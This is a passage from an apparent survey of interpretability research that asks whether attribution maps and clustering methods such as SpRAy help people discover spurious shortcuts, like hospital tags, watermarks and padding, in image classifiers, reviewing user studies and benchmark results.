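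Their results still matter for a survey, because errors in the individual maps carry over into it. Random noise does the least harm, since averaging reduces it. If a network always uses the same patch of ocean, averaging 100 maps with independent noise cuts the noise to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors. If the positive-only rule marks the Atlantic as raising the output whenever the Atlantic actually lowers it, ten thousand maps will repeat the mistake, and the reader may take the repetition for confirmation.

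The zeros are worse because they hide strategies altogether. If a network classifies a film as healthy partly because the corner is empty, and an empty corner has the value 0, input times gradient will score the corner as zero on every such film. A reader then has no chance of recognising the strategy, however many maps they examine.

Comparing several methods would catch some of these errors, since Deep SHAP, for example, doesn't automatically score zeros as zero. But if a survey needs 299 inputs to find a strategy present in 1% of them, applying all twelve methods from the study of convolutional networks would produce 3,588 maps, which would take about 30 hours to read instead of 2.5. Mamalakis and colleagues also recommend explaining the classes that the network rejected, which would double the number of maps if there are two classes.

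## Can people find a failure they do not already suspect?

A reader who looks at an explanation that reveals a failure still has to work out what is wrong with the model. The best-known evidence that people can do this comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to show that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow classified as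 a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky.

Before seeing an explanation, 12 of the 27 students said the classifier might be using the snow or the background, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted in the same ten pictures, 25 named the snow and only 3 trusted the classifier.

That is a big change, but the test was easy. The two errors were clear clues to the snow, and almost half of the students had spotted it without help. Every picture had a background, so nobody had to search for an affected one. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look at the pictures without explanations.

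*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* repeats the wolf experiment with better controls. Its 242 participants studied 15 pictures along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers on new pictures without any explanation. The network was wrong on half of the pictures, so naming the animal correctly didn't help. While studying, one group saw no explanation maps, and another saw fake maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and were unrelated to the network. In the last of three rounds, people without maps predicted 63% of the answers correctly, people with fake maps 61%, and people with Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed from a late layer of the network, 84%. Two of the other five methods also helped significantly.

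So people can use maps to discover a strategy that nobody has described to them, at least when the strategy shows in every picture and is as easy to name as snow. The participants also knew they had to work out how the network behaved.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) study the harder problem of whether an engineer can use explanations to discover a defect she does not already suspect. They imagine that she receives a finished model that detects knee arthritis from radiographs. The model relies on a hospital tag, and nobody has mentioned the tag to her.

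To find out, they trained networks on three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a spurious signal (a text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

A network doesn't always learn to use such a signal, so they checked. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's answer for a clean picture $x$, let $x^+$ be the same picture with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that the signal accompanied in training. The spurious score is

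$$\Pr\big[\hat y(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big],$$

the probability that adding the signal switches the answer to $j$. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look, on which identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

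- *Known signal*: the flawed network's map of a picture with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern*: the flawed network's map of a clean picture, against a sound network's map of the same picture. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
- *False alarm*: the two networks' maps of a picture with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the sound network would look just as suspicious.

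These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
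| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that throws away negative signals on the way back through the network.)

The maps highlight the tag fairly well when it is there, but they mostly miss the blur even in pictures that have it, so knowing about the blur in advance would hardly help. Guided backpropagation scores best on the known tag and worst on the other two tag comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's upper layers, which would explain why guided backpropagation's maps of two different networks look so alike.

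The false alarms are worse than they appear in the table. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the ideal map, which highlights only the tag, to maps from the networks without the flaw. For dogs, the gradient maps from these networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for the flawed networks. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from it whether the network was flawed.

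Two other kinds of explanation had the same trouble with unknown signals. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate that anything was wrong. Software that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tried.

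The other kind of explanation ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. According to Adebayo and colleagues, to find the failure this way, the user has to start from a picture that contains the tag and notice that the top-ranked training pictures have tags too.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The similarity scores don't involve any people, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants heard in advance about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

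| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to clearly reject the flawed model. Even with a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

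This is correct, but the explanations seem to have made people hesitate about the flawed model even without a warning. It got a median rating of 4 from people who saw only predictions and 3 from people who saw any kind of explanation, and the researchers mark those lower ratings as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's median stayed at 4.

A participant who hesitated and gave a rating of 3 may still have been unable to say what was wrong, and an engineer who can't say what is wrong doesn't know which inputs to worry about. The medians are also rather coarse. People who got a warning and saw only predictions preferred the flawed model to the sound one, which is hard to explain except as noise or as a sign that the flawed model's predictions looked good.

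### Do maps of clean pictures give the flaw away?

Adebayo and colleagues compare a flawed network's maps of pictures without the tag to a sound network's, and take their similarity to show that the maps give no sign of an unknown signal. This is the weakest part of their argument. Nearly identical maps would leave users unable to tell the networks apart, but for three of the four attribution methods, the similarity is only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak or barely above weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb.

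They may still be right about the user. The engineer in their example has one network and one set of maps, so she would need to know what a sound network's maps look like to see that hers are odd.

Also, any two networks will produce somewhat different maps. Krell and colleagues found this with networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Adebayo and colleagues' published tables don't include the similarity between two *sound* networks' maps of the same clean picture. If that similarity were also about 0.4, the differences would have nothing to do with the tag.

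Having a second model to compare does seem to help people. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a collection of online discussions about Christianity and atheism, in which message headers and authors' names give away the topic. A classifier trained on the raw text was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages but 57.3% accurate on real websites. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, and most picked the second, which did better on websites. The researchers had not planted this flaw, which was already in the data. But the workers were looking at messages that contained the misleading words, and the researchers had already built the better classifier.

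In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the human user with a second machine-learning model, which classified a network as flawed or sound from an explanation alone. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones. They trained the second model on explanations of 70 flawed and 70 sound networks, then tested it on the other 60.

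The idea has a basis in information theory. If the judge is as good as possible, its average error in bits (the cross-entropy loss) is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{sound}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. The divergence is 0 if flawed and sound networks produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real judges fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

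The experiments used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or overall noise as the signal, and integrated gradients as the attribution method. The judge was right about 72% to 83% of the maps on the first collection and at least 98% on the second. The gap was wider for clean pictures of classes unrelated to the signal, where the judge got 59% to 69% right on the first collection and at least 98% on the second.

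This largely answers the worry about random starting weights, at least for simple shapes. The test networks were new to the judge, so it couldn't have succeeded by memorising their individual quirks. Maps of clean pictures can therefore contain evidence of a flaw.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that the earlier similarity scores can stay high when the maps are replaced with pure noise. The known-signal measure was 0.965 for noise, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Their own score fell from 0.823 to 0.512, close to what guessing would give.

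None of this helps the engineer much. The judge needed labelled maps from 140 networks, half of which had the exact flaw it was meant to detect, and Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate judge for each signal. Someone who could do this would already know about the signal and could just test for the flaw by pasting the signal onto some pictures. The judge also labels a network "flawed" without identifying the flaw. Cardozo and colleagues say that the maps of clean pictures show no obvious sign that a person could use, and call for new methods to extract the information.

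*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that tries to find flaws without labelled examples of them. It splits a trained network's internal activity into concepts, then checks how each concept would change if the network took a small step towards correcting a mistake. In the wolf example, correcting a missed wolf would increase "snow", and correcting a husky mistaken for a wolf would reduce it. Spurious concepts tend to show this pattern much more than concepts that really belong to the class. However, the method needs mistakes to work from, and a test set that shares the training data's flaw may contain few.

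A mistake on a picture without the spurious signal can also be traced to the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that mistook a sheep for a cow because it had learned to rely on an artificial red patch. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the patch because it wasn't in the picture. When the researchers found the training picture that most influenced the mistake and mapped which of its pixels mattered, the red patch stood out. So a user doesn't always have to follow Adebayo and colleagues' advice to start from a picture that contains the signal, but they do need access to the training data.

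### Watermarks that the network had never seen

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the false alarms more recently in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. In the third, the training pictures had no watermarks.

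The networks from the first condition learned the shortcut. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an attribution map reveals what a network has learned, it should therefore highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others.

Across five attribution methods, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, and whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

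Clark and colleagues think the maps mainly respond to whatever is visually striking. They tested this by storing the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks performed just as well, but two of the methods now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark.

They used one standard type of convolutional network and left the attribution methods on their default settings. They also ignored whether each score was positive or negative, and a signed map might have shown that the watermark consistently counted towards "dog". So the result may not be quite as bad as it looks, but the pattern matches what Adebayo and colleagues found for tags.

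For someone searching for failures, then, a highlighted watermark is little more than a reason to test whether the network relies on it. If maps highlight every striking object, whether or not the network uses it, most of these tests will find nothing, and the person running them may give up before reaching one that reveals a failure.

### Showing people synthesised images instead

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark around 12 flaws planted in an image classifier. Four were triggered by patches like the smiley face, each of which made the network give a specific wrong answer. Four were triggered by visual styles, such as a jaguar-fur look across the whole picture. The last four were triggered by ordinary objects, so the network might label a picture containing a fork "cicada".

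They first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained the patches, which is the best case for an attribution map. They measured how well each map correlated with the true outline of the patch, and compared the methods with a simple edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods beat it by a little on average.

An early version of this comparison included a blank map and measured the average distance between each map and the true outline. All but one of the methods did worse than the blank map almost every time. This result is less informative than the comparison with the edge detector, because a blank map is hard to beat on that measure. The patch covers 64 by 64 pixels of a picture 224 pixels square, or about 8%, so a blank map has a distance of 0.08. A map that marked the patch perfectly but gave every other pixel a score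 of 0.1 would score worse, with a distance of 0.09, though anyone who looked at it would see the patch at once.

Casper and colleagues then tested their alternative, software that constructs an image or a patch to trigger a chosen output. Some of the better tools steer an image generator so the patches look like objects instead of static. If a network has learned to classify smiley faces as bullfrogs, a patch built to trigger "bullfrog" may contain something like a smiley face.

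The study had 1,000 participants. Each of the nine tools had its results shown to a separate group of 100, and another 100 people saw the results of all nine. For each flaw, participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best tools did clearly better than that, but no tool led them to the right answer more than half the time. Combining all the tools helped slightly, and no tool worked for the visual styles.

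The study didn't show attribution maps to people, so it can't directly establish whether the synthesised images work better. Those images don't depend on the user's data, but the test was easier than a real search. The tools were given the wrong class to target, out of 1,000, and the participants were shown a list that included the right trigger. Casper and colleagues add that planted flaws tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find.

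One of their tools also found failures that nobody had planted. It makes synthetic patches, then searches about 265,000 pieces of real photographs for those that affect the network in a similar way. It found that pasting a cat onto a picture of an envelope could make the network answer "carton", and pasting young children onto a picture of a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle". In a search across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, it produced 50,000 patches, and 6.9% of them changed the network's answer to the intended one at least half the time. The figure was 10.4% for patches cut from pictures of the intended class.

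These are the kind of discoveries that a search for failure modes is meant to produce. Software did the searching, and people only had to look at ten similar patches at the end and recognize that they showed cats. However, the patches have to be pasted in, and photographs with a cat pasted at random onto an envelope may be rare in practice.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent research with users tests whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, rather than find failures they don't already suspect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned from 20 heatmaps of time series, with feedback, and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more. *CoAX* (2026) reports a similar task with 335 participants, using tabular data on wine, income and forests. Predicting a model's answers is useful evidence of understanding, but someone can predict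 nearly all of them and still not know about a failure that affects one input in a thousand.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) comes closer to the question of reliability. Its 60 participants saw explanations from methods including LIME and SHAP, and had to choose which model would be most accurate on new data. As in the experiment with the two text classifiers, participants had the advantage of comparing models.

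In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), six people with AI experience used an augmented-reality tool to look for weaknesses in object detectors. This is close to a real search, since they had no particular flaw to confirm. However, they knew there were weaknesses to find, because the researchers had chosen objects that look alike to challenge the detectors. Six people are too few to estimate how often such a search would succeed.

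The study most relevant to unsuspected failures is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026). The researchers gave crowd workers a discriminatory model and varied what accompanied the explanation, such as statistics about the model's accuracy. They then checked the participants' written answers for signs that they had noticed the discrimination by race or gender. As the title indicates, the additions led to unjustified support for the model. They were not meant to help people find the problem, but explanations in commercial software often come with similar material.

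Researchers have retested only some of the older findings, and they used fairly old kinds of network. The repeat of the wolf experiment used the same network design as the original. Clark and colleagues retested the false alarms in 2026, but on a standard convolutional network, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. The experiments by Adebayo and by Casper relied largely on ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The similarity scores could easily differ on the much larger vision models of 2026. The difficulty people had in the user studies seems more likely to persist, because a larger network doesn't make it easier for people to recognise a problem they have never thought of.

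## Can thousands of maps be summarised into the model's strategies?

Software can compute an attribution map for every picture in a dataset. If a program then picked out the maps worth looking at, or sorted them into groups, a person searching for failures could skip most of them. Whether this helps depends on whether the summary keeps the rare and unexpected strategies, which it can easily lose.

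### Picking a few explanations to read

LIME comes with a selection procedure called submodular pick. The user sets a budget, which is the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the procedure tries to fill it with explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. It starts from a table $W$ with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s score on input $i$, ignoring its sign. For text, the importance of a feature is

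$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

and the value of a set of inputs $V$ is the total importance of the features that matter in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

Finding the best set would take too long, so the procedure adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that increases $c$ the most. This guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible value of $c$.

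Submodular pick can be very good at finding rare strategies. Suppose only one of 1,000 bone radiographs has a hospital tag. Someone reading them in random order would probably open hundreds before reaching it. But in the invented classifier, the tagged radiograph is the only one where both the tag and the bone have nonzero Shapley values, so submodular pick selects it first.

Real data have many more features than this. In the LIME paper's test of the procedure with people, each person read six documents with six highlighted words in each, so they saw at most 36 different words. The square root reduces the advantage of common words but doesn't remove it. A word that scores 0.5 in a hundred documents has an importance of 7.1, while one that scores 0.5 in a single document has an importance of 0.7. A rare misleading word is therefore at a disadvantage among the thousands of candidates for those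 36 places.

The developers also ran a simulation with pairs of classifiers that were equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. They had added ten artificial features that were misleading in the training and validation data. A simulated user chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the explanations than when they were selected at random, especially when there were few explanations. However, this user recognised every artificial feature it saw.

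Photographs are harder to summarise because each feature has to mean the same thing in every picture. Patch 12 might be a horse's leg in one photograph and sky in the next. The developers suggested describing patches by properties that can be compared across pictures, such as their colours, but left this for later work.

### What an average leaves out

Another simple summary is to average each feature's SHAP values over a dataset. Suppose a film's brightness adds 0.4 to the disease score at one hospital and subtracts 0.4 at another, and each hospital supplies half the films. The mean is 0, which makes brightness look irrelevant. The mean absolute value is 0.4, which shows that brightness matters but not that it raises the score at one hospital and lowers it at the other.

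Even together, the mean and the mean size are not enough to identify two strategies. If the values were spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the mean would also be 0 and the mean size 0.4, but there would be no distinct groups. A plot of all the values for one feature would distinguish these cases, but a strategy usually involves several features, and the plot would not show which ones change together.

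Averaging heatmaps works better in some cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the maps for each class of object. The older classifier's scores for horses were concentrated in the lower left corner, where the source tags were, and its scores for boats were concentrated along the bottom, because it was recognising the water. An average can therefore expose a common strategy that always uses the same part of the picture. But the average map for ships mostly highlights the centre, which hides the fact that the network recognises some ships by their sails and others by their wheelhouses.

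Summarising each class with a single number can lose even more information. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the average score of pixels outside an object with the average inside it. By this measure, their neural network depended little on the surroundings of aeroplanes, even though it used the padding at the borders of aeroplane pictures.

### How spectral relevance analysis sorts the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues exposed the padding with a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It looks for groups of similar maps, on the assumption that pictures the model handles in the same way will have similar maps. The analysis covers one class of object at a time and has six steps:

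1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 by adding up the scores in each block. (Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.)
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and $w_{ij} = 0$ if they don't.
4. Put the $w_{ij}$ in a matrix $W$, and the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Calculate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $L = D - W$, which is called the graph Laplacian.
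5. List the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
6. Sort the maps into groups with a standard clustering algorithm, using the eigenvectors as coordinates. A person then looks at some maps from each group and decides what they have in common.

The Laplacian is useful because of what it does to a list $v$ that assigns one number to each map:

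$$v^\top L\, v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This is zero only if every pair of linked maps has the same number. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so two independent assignments give zero and $L$ has two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected groups.

For example, take six maps that form two triangles, with every map linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one correctly indicates two groups. Now add a link between one map in each triangle. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now only one connected group, but the jump after the second eigenvalue is still easy to see. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to

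$$(1,\; 1,\; 0.56,\; -0.56,\; -1,\; -1),$$

so the sign of each entry shows which triangle the map belongs to. The two maps with the extra link are closest to zero.

Real maps rarely form completely separate groups, so SpRAy relies on small eigenvalues followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues also rescale the Laplacian to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

The method can't cleanly separate groups below a certain size. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures in the class. A typical ImageNet class has 1,300 pictures, so with the natural logarithm each map has about seven neighbours. If only five pictures share a strategy, each of their maps has at most four neighbours from the same group, and its remaining links must go to other groups. The five pictures might still appear as outliers in a plot, but they can't form a separate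 group.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the older classifier's maps of horse pictures. The eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. The classifier recognised some pictures by the horse and rider, and others by wooden hurdles and similar objects from riding competitions. The other two strategies both relied on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

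They then ran the same analysis on the pictures and on the neural network's maps. In both cases the largest jump between eigenvalues came after the first one, which indicates one large group. The tags take up so few pixels that they hardly affect how similar two pictures look, but they dominate the older classifier's maps because that classifier relies on them. This is the best argument for clustering maps, since clustering the pictures would not have separated the ones with tags.

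The tag was also always in roughly the same place, which matters because SpRAy compares maps position by position. That comparison is probably why one flaw produced two groups. A tag that could appear anywhere in the picture might be spread over many groups or have no group of its own.

For aeroplanes, large gaps between the neural network's eigenvalues suggested several distinct strategies. A small group of maps highlighted the padding at the top and bottom, which repeated the pixels at the pictures' edges. To check whether the network was using the padding, the researchers replaced it with mirrored picture content, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the picture to avoid padding. Every change lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it the most.

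The older classifier also recognised aeroplanes by an even background in the upper part of the picture, especially at the top left. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this in a two-dimensional plot of the maps, but it was much less apparent from the eigenvalues.

SpRAy groups the maps, but a person had to recognise the source tags in two of the groups and realise that a horse classifier shouldn't need the tags. The claim that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" is therefore too generous.

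### From twenty classes to a thousand

The horse pictures came from a collection with 20 classes, few enough for a person to compare the eigenvalues of each. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by giving each class a score for how clearly its maps separate into groups. The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard method that looks for the direction $u$ in which groups are far apart compared with their own width. For one way of dividing the maps into groups, $C$, the separability is essentially

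$$R(C) = \max_u \frac{u^\top S^{(b)} u}{u^\top S^{(w)} u},$$

where $S^{(b)}$ measures the spread between the groups' centres and $S^{(w)}$ the spread within the groups. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average of $R(C)$ over several clusterings. A person can then start with the classes that have the highest scores.

Anders and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured a fifth of its training images and trained a separate network. The scores identified most of the networks that had learned to use the colour, but they erred in both directions. The network with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, yet its score was close to zero. The network with coloured 1s had a high score but was much less affected by the colour.

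On ImageNet, they looked for spurious signals by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the ranking agreed well with what they found. In the other two samples, it did little better than chance. Some classes had spurious signals even though their scores were in the lowest 2%. (The researchers relied on their own judgement of what counted as a spurious signal, so these comparisons are approximate.)

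A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but classes with low scores may also contain failures. The scores are good enough for finding a few failures quickly, but finding all of them would still require checking the other 980 classes.

The inspection did find interesting groups. Many of the laptop images showed the same computer-drawn laptop with different patterns on its lid. One group of garbage truck images shared a watermark, and one group of stole (shawl) images showed mannequins whose heads the maps highlighted. Carton images had two watermarks, one of which also appeared in other classes.

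For swimming trunks, Anders and colleagues divided the maps into 32 groups and left out each in turn to see which contributed most to the score. The top two groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The group that contributed third most showed men's bare upper bodies, which the network was using as evidence of trunks. Someone who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed this.

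The researchers also tested how much some of the signals mattered by adding them to every validation picture. Adding the pattern of jigsaw pieces from pictures of puzzles made the network's accuracy collapse. Adding the watermark from pictures of garbage trucks made little difference, although that group had stood out clearly from the others. How clearly a group stands out therefore doesn't indicate how much harm the strategy can do.

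### Splitting each map into parts

Clustering puts each picture in one group, but a network may use several kinds of evidence in the same picture. It might recognise basketball by the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes a method that splits a single map into parts like these.

The method works at a layer in the middle of the network. Let $a$ be the list of neuron activations at that layer, and let $c$ hold each active neuron's LRP score divided by its activation. The method searches for groups of directions $U_1, \dots, U_K$, called subspaces, that contribute strongly to the output. The contribution of subspace $k$ is

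$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

The subspaces are orthogonal and together span the layer's activation space, so their contributions $R_k$ add up to the total score. Propagating each $R_k$ back to the pixels separately produces one heatmap per subspace.

The researchers tested this on a known flaw, a network's use of a watermark of Chinese characters to recognise cartons. They split the maps of cartons into four parts and saw that the fourth highlighted the watermark. They then measured how well the fourth part's contribution distinguished pictures with the watermark from pictures without it. They used AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the watermark scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. This subspace reached 0.909, compared with 0.842 for SpRAy with the same number of groups.

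This is a modest improvement on one flaw in one class. The test also measured how well the affected pictures could be separated, not whether the flaw could be discovered, because the researchers knew about the watermark and could choose the subspace and the SpRAy group that matched it best. They expect a larger advantage when a spurious signal appears in different places, because comparing maps position by position should work worst there.

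They also checked that the subspace contributed to the network's errors. When they put watermarks on a quarter of the pictures of other objects, such as crates and envelopes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the fourth subspace's excess contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 points. The rest of the watermark's effect presumably went through other parts of the network.

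### How well does SpRAy recover known groups?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets, each with a known spurious feature. They wanted to use SpRAy to label every training and validation image, because many methods for correcting a flawed network need these labels.

One dataset, Squares, consists of drawings of a square on a background. The network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. Two datasets used photographs of celebrities. In one, the network had to recognise smiles, and a watermark tended to be more opaque on smiling faces. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. The last two datasets were medical. One contained the tissue images, whose colours differed between two hospitals, and the other contained images of ovarian follicles, which tend to be larger when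 they are more mature.

Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except the follicles, each with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, 490 images in each class followed the spurious pattern and 10 broke it. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two kinds of image, and the other had 490 of one kind and 10 of the other. The table shows how well SpRAy recovered the small groups. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

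| Dataset | Spurious feature | True size of small groups | Images SpRAy put in them | Correct images among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | 10 | No usable groups | – |
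| Blond, both versions | Gender | 10 and 10; 10 | No usable groups | – |
| Tissue, symmetric | Colour | 10 and 10 | None and 11 | 8 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | Colour | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

SpRAy did very well on Squares and much worse on nearly everything else. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, it found the small group, but only about two-thirds of its labels were right in the evenly split class, where guessing would get half right.

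Delzer and Bender blame the complexity of the features and the tiny size of the groups. Gender affects many parts of a photograph, including the hair, eyebrows, chin and make-up, so it doesn't produce one recognisable pattern of scores. Ten photographs may also differ from each other as much as they differ from the other 490. The watermark was harder than the horse tag because every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied, with no natural boundary between faint and bold.

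Sometimes the maps formed groups for a different reason. SpRAy separated a few healthy tissue images that had a black bar across them, instead of the ones with an unusual colour. In the blond-hair dataset, the maps often grouped by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for the features they had chosen, but someone searching for unknown flaws would want to know about the black bar. The researchers had no labels for the black bar or the background colour, so they couldn't test how much the networks relied on them.

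Labelling every image is also harder than noticing a flaw. In the symmetric smiling dataset, the network relied on the watermark in most pictures, and Delzer and Bender show individual heatmaps that highlight it clearly. A person could have found that flaw from a few maps, even though SpRAy couldn't sort the pictures correctly.

In another way, Delzer and Bender's test was easier than a real search, because they knew what the groups should look like. They plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand, because four automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and plotting methods until the groups looked right. One plotting method, UMAP, often broke a large group into several pieces, which could easily mislead someone who didn't know how many strategies to expect. Delzer and Bender doubt that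 someone without their prior knowledge could have reproduced their results.

Poor labels can also do harm when people use them to correct a model. On the follicles, the uncorrected network had an average accuracy of 72.5% across the four groups. One correction method raised this to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. However, the results were erratic. On symmetric Squares, the same method did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

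### Grouping errors without maps

Slice discovery is an alternative that needs no attribution maps. A slice is a group of similar inputs on which the model does unusually badly. The software converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position, with similar inputs close together. It then looks for regions with many errors.

Spotlight, which Greg d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes its embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under test. It gives more weight to inputs near a centre point, and adjusts the centre and width of the region to maximise the weighted average error. A minimum region size prevents it from selecting only one or two bad predictions.

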